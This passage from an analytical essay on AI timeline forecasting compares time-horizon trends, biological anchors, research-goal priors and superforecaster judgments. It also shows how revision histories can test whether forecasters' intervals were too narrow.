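All of these corrections assume that the trend continues. Evidence from inside AI companies gives reasons to doubt this in both directions.

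In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark tasks are the wrong reference set because researchers choose tasks that a computer can grade as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks was much shorter than benchmarks implied, and it grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This growth record covers only four months at one company, but the tasks are closer to what most people mean by a month of work.

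METR's own investigation of Anthropic points the other way. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI) reports that METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though the company redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. If time horizons had also grown twice as fast, the 89-day doubling time would have halved and AI would have reached the month-long task in July 2026, but the 228-task suite couldn't have shown whether that happened.

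Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, predicts that it will in 2026 or 2027. Companies have recently spent much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once this training takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets, they can no longer increase it as quickly.

### Mixing the fits

A forecaster who isn't sure which fit to trust can give each one a probability. The next table does this for the forecast from Opus 4.5. It assumes that each doubling time has the same proportional error as the middle one and ignores error in the starting horizon.

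| Weight on 89 / 131 / 196 days | Median date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 | September 2027 | May 2027 to January 2028 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | September 2027 | December 2026 to November 2028 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | February 2027 | December 2026 to July 2028 |
| 80 / 16 / 4 | February 2027 | December 2026 to December 2027 |

Equal weights make the interval about three times as wide without moving the median. Putting 80% of the weight on the fastest fit moves the median seven months earlier but leaves the interval wide.

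The last two rows differ by six percentage points of weight, and the upper bound moves by seven months. When an interval leaves 5% in each tail, a slow fit with a weight of 4% can have little effect on the upper bound, because it can't fill the tail by itself. At a weight of 10%, it determines where the bound falls. Similarly, a forecaster can list an extreme reference class, give it a small weight, and end up with almost the same interval as if she had left it out.

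### Choosing the shape of the curve

The best-known forecast based on time horizons comes from the model published with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineers do, but faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended the time-horizon trend along several possible curves.

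On one of those curves, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time needed for all the doublings that could ever follow is

$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. This curve has a probability of 40% to 45% in the model.

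In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long criticism of the model. He objected that there was little evidence for this curve, that the model treated the 10% as exactly known, and that its curves fitted past horizons poorly. He also drew six curves that arguably fit the same data, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The 11 data points are too few to decide among such curves, so the choice has to rest on something other than the data.

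The authors accepted several of the corrections and paid him $500. Together with other fixes, these moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. But the authors defended the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must outrun any exponential at some point. They also said that a rough model improves on intuition alone, which most people would otherwise use.

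Their argument is a reason to include an accelerating curve, but they don't say when the acceleration starts, which is a serious gap in a forecast for the next few years. The median moved by more than two years after corrections to the model, without any new outcomes. An interval that allows only for error in the model's inputs doesn't cover mistakes in the model itself.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the project's forecasters use judgment to adjust their model's output. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was December 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Extrapolating the measured horizons would give a date after 2050 only if growth slowed drastically, so the long upper tail comes from his doubts about the trend.

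### Comparing AI with biology

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, used several comparisons from the start. She forecast when someone could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she estimated it from biology.

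Her lowest estimate started from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. The other four fell in between. One was based on the size of the human genome, and three were based on the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, with different assumptions about how long the network must run to get each piece of feedback.

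These comparisons differ by 17 powers of ten, so using all of them produces a much wider range than using any one, but how much wider depends on their weights. Cotra gave 65% to the three neural-network estimates, 10% each to the genome and to evolution, 5% to the human lifetime, and the last 10% to the possibility that none of them was enough. The central estimate therefore came mostly from three versions of one idea, and the lifetime comparison had just enough weight to fill the lower tail of a 90% interval.

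*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares Cotra's results with those of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required and replaced some of her other inputs with the superforecasters' forecasts.

| Chance that the required computation is affordable | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
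|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Some inputs from superforecasters | 3% | 20% | 61% |

Cotra's figures imply an 80% interval from about 2031 to some time after 2100. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median moves from the early 2050s to about 2080. Both rows use the same biological comparisons, so the shift comes entirely from inputs that all the comparisons share. Any change in expected spending or computing costs moves every comparison's date in the same direction. If the three neural-network estimates count as one, there are about four comparisons, and all of them depend on the same forecast of how much computing people will be able to afford.

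Cotra also warned that affordable computation wasn't the same as transformative AI. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when other obstacles could delay it, and to understate the chance late in the century, when researchers might have found another way to build it.

### Comparing AI with past research goals

Tom Davidson's 2021 report, also for Open Philanthropy, used the record of other ambitious projects and set aside nearly everything specific to AI. He treated each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI). He estimated the chance of success in the first year from several reference classes, including technologies that scientists had set out to build, inventions with very large effects, and famous mathematical conjectures. They suggested a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,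 with a central estimate of about 1 in 300.

Each failure then lowers the estimate. If *p* is the first-year chance and *n* is the number of failed years, a standard form of the rule is

$$P(\text{success next year}) = \frac{1}{1/p + n}$$

If the first-year chance *p* is 1 in 300, the annual chance falls to 1 in 364 after *n* = 64 failed years. The chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is *k*/(1/*p* + *n* + *k* − 1). The next table applies these formulas from the end of 2020. The interval bounds are calculated from the rule, and Davidson did not offer them as forecasts.

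| First-year chance | AGI by end of 2036 | 5% chance by | 95% chance by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 2029 | the year 5100 |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 2040 | the year 8900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 2076 | the year 22,000 |
| Equal mix of the three | 4.9% | 2037 | the year 11,800 |

One reference class alone makes the interval extremely wide, because 64 failures are consistent both with a project that needs another century and with one that needs ten thousand years. Adding the other two first-year chances to the central one makes the lower bound three years earlier. Planning depends on the probability over the next few decades, which varies sixfold depending on which class gets the weight.

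Davidson's overall estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. It was higher than 4.2% because he also measured attempts by the amount of research and computing power, both of which were growing quickly. Redefining an attempt this way raised the estimate almost as much as changing the first-year chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100 would have. His reference classes also overlap, since a famous invention can be something that scientists set out to build, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

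### What judgment rests on

The tournament's forecasters didn't have to name a reference class. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters had a median date of 2060 and a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120. Another 23 or 24 experts in AI and other catastrophic risks had a median of 2046 and an interval of 2029 to 2097.

These bounds are medians across each group, so half of the superforecasters put their 0.05 fractile before 2035 and half put it later. Like averaging bounds, taking medians doesn't widen the interval when people disagree. Averaging the two groups' probabilities wouldn't widen it much either, because their intervals are already wide and mostly overlap. The combined lower bound has to fall between 2029 and 2035, and the upper bound between 2097 and 2120. Mixing the time-horizon fits tripled the width because each fit was narrow and they disagreed.

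There were also fewer independent opinions than forecasters. The superforecasters worked in teams and tried to persuade each other, and by the end the standard deviation of their medians had fallen by 38%, though it rose by 35% among the nine AI specialists. Some teams cited Cotra's report, so the judgment-based forecasts partly reuse its biological comparisons. Others argued over whether to rely on recent progress or the longer record, which is the same choice as where to start the time-horizon trend.

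How the milestone was defined affected the forecasts even more than who made them. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. They gave only a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined by growth of more than 15% in world output in one year. Yet as a group they had put a 50% chance on "advanced AI" by 2060. The first two milestones are harder to reach than the third, but that doesn't explain why only about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance while about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent.

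The table below puts the forecasts side by side. The milestones differ, so the widths show only roughly which methods claim to know more.

| Forecast | Reference set | Roughly independent cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2023, month-long task | AI systems on one suite of tasks | One trend | May 2027 to February 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AI equal to top experts | The same trend, plus judgment | One trend and one person's doubts about it | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 |
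| Cotra, affordable computation | Brains, genome and evolution | About four, with one shared cost forecast | 80%: about 2031 to after 2100 |
| Davidson, AGI | Past research goals and inventions | A handful of overlapping classes | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, advanced AI | Unstated | Fewer than the 32 to 34 people | 90%: 2035 to 2120 |
| Tournament experts, advanced AI | Unstated | Fewer than the 23 or 24 people | 90%: 2029 to 2097 |

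### The case for broad timelines

Well-informed experts have disagreed for years about when AI will transform the world, using evidence from different fields that no one person can fully judge. Some people conclude that everyone should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Someone who settles on a narrow range must believe that most of the experts outside it are wrong, and she seldom has good reason to.

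The experts' forecasts are also broader than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AI to match top experts soon, but his 80% interval for when this will happen spans more than 20 years. His distribution gives about a 28% chance that it will happen during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

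A broad forecast of when transformative AI will arrive affects what people should do. If a book would take five years to write and influence anyone, and there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first, the book loses about a fifth of its expected benefit. That is seldom a reason to give it up. The same reasoning supports preparing for an early arrival even if a late one is more likely. Critics reply that early arrival deserves more attention than its probability alone would justify, because fewer people have prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Someone can accept this argument about priorities and still keep a broad forecast.

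The argument is strong against a forecast as narrow as May 2027 to February 2028, but forecasters' disagreement isn't enough to determine how wide the interval should be. AI forecasters read each other's work and watch the same trends, so they may share errors that mixing their forecasts wouldn't remove. A range from next year to the next century also doesn't help a government decide whether to act this year or in ten years.

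### If nothing resembles AI

A more basic objection is that no reference class fits. Cotra defines transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, and the only other change on that scale may be the spread of farming. With two cases, the range between them contains the next one only a third of the time, even if all three come from the same process. A forecaster can get more cases by adding electricity, computers or the internet, but then she has to assume that AI will arrive and spread like a much smaller change.

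People who reject every reference class still have to make some assumption, such as that AGI needs an insight that has the same chance of arriving each year. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and a median of ten years gives a 90% interval from about nine months to 43 years. The upper bound is 58 times the lower one, whatever the median. This interval is wide without using any analogues, but the forecaster still needs a basis for choosing the median.

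The objection is therefore a stronger argument against narrow ranges than against using reference classes. Someone who says that AI is unlike railways, brains and earlier software has no better basis for a two-year interval than someone who uses all three. When the target's own class has no record, the interval should account for differences between classes, as the two-level calculation in an earlier section showed. But we can't get the size of those differences from that calculation when the target would be the first of its kind.

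### Checking forecasts by their revisions

Forecasters can check part of their own precision before the outcome is known. If a forecaster uses her information consistently, she can't expect her mean date to move in a particular direction. If she expected next year's news to make it earlier, she should make it earlier now. Each revision therefore averages zero given what she knew before it, and the revisions are uncorrelated, so the expected square of the total change equals the sum of the expected squares of the revisions.

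Let *X* be the date of the milestone, and let *M*₀, *M*₁, …, *M*ₜ be her successive means. Then

$$E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t}(M_i-M_{i-1})^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}_0(X) - E\left[\mathrm{Var}_t(X)\right] \le \mathrm{Var}_0(X)$$

Var₀ is the variance of her first forecast, and Varₜ is the variance that remains after the last revision. On average, her squared revisions can't add up to more than Var₀.

Suppose a forecaster's first 90% interval is 2030 to 2050 and her forecast follows a normal curve, so its standard deviation is about 6 years and its variance about 37. If she then moves her mean by five years three times, the squared revisions total 75, about twice the initial variance. A consistent forecaster will see a total that large at most half the time, because her average total cannot exceed the initial variance. One such history is weak evidence against her, but if most of a group's forecasts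 moved this much, their first intervals were probably too narrow.

The AI Futures Project's published history of its forecasters' AGI dates allows a rough version of this check. Eli Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 by April 2025, then moved later, to January 2035, by January 2026. Including the smaller steps, the squared revisions add up to about 271, so his initial standard deviation should have been at least 16 or 17 years. His 2021 forecast was much broader, with just over a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 and about a third of the probability after 2100.

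Kokotajlo's squared revisions add up to about 809, equivalent to a standard deviation of 28 years. Almost all of that comes from two revisions, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, and then to 2030 in November 2020. His 2018 forecast was broad enough to allow for both. It gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and if the median was 2070, a normal curve through those two points has a standard deviation of about 57 years. His revisions since November 2020 are equivalent to a standard deviation of only about three years.

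Neither history suggests that the interval was too narrow, but the check is rough. The rule applies to means, and these are medians, which can drift even when a forecaster is consistent. The project inferred each of Kokotajlo's first two medians from a single probability. The definitions also changed. Lifland's 2021 figures were for transformative AI, and Kokotajlo's 2030 was for a "point of no return". In addition, Lifland moved his dates earlier five times in a row. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be about 1 in 16.

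If a milestone may never arrive, its date has no finite mean or variance. Forecasters can instead track the probability *p* that it arrives by a fixed year, an outcome with variance *p*(1 − *p*). A consistent forecaster who starts at 10% can rise to 50% at most one time in five, because the milestone should arrive in half of those cases but in only 10% of all cases. Lifland's probability for 2036 rose from a little over 10% to over 50%, so he was either somewhat unlucky or too confident at the start.

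The time-horizon trend does worse on this check. With its older tasks, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. With its new suite, the estimate fell to 131 days. If the first interval was a 95% one, as in METR's original paper, the revision on a logarithmic scale was about 1.9 standard deviations, and its square was 3.5 times the initial variance. The new estimate is just inside the old interval, but METR notes that the interval described what an entirely new set of tasks might show, and most of the tasks were the same. METR also thinks the new suite measures a slightly different trend.

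A forecaster with a broad interval should expect to make a large revision now and then, so large revisions don't always mean that someone made a mistake. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's findings about Anthropic moved many people towards earlier dates, and that anyone who made a major update must have misjudged something before. That is too strict as a general rule, but fairer as a criticism of people who had been nearly sure. By Zvi's account, one researcher had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's best estimate was about 2.
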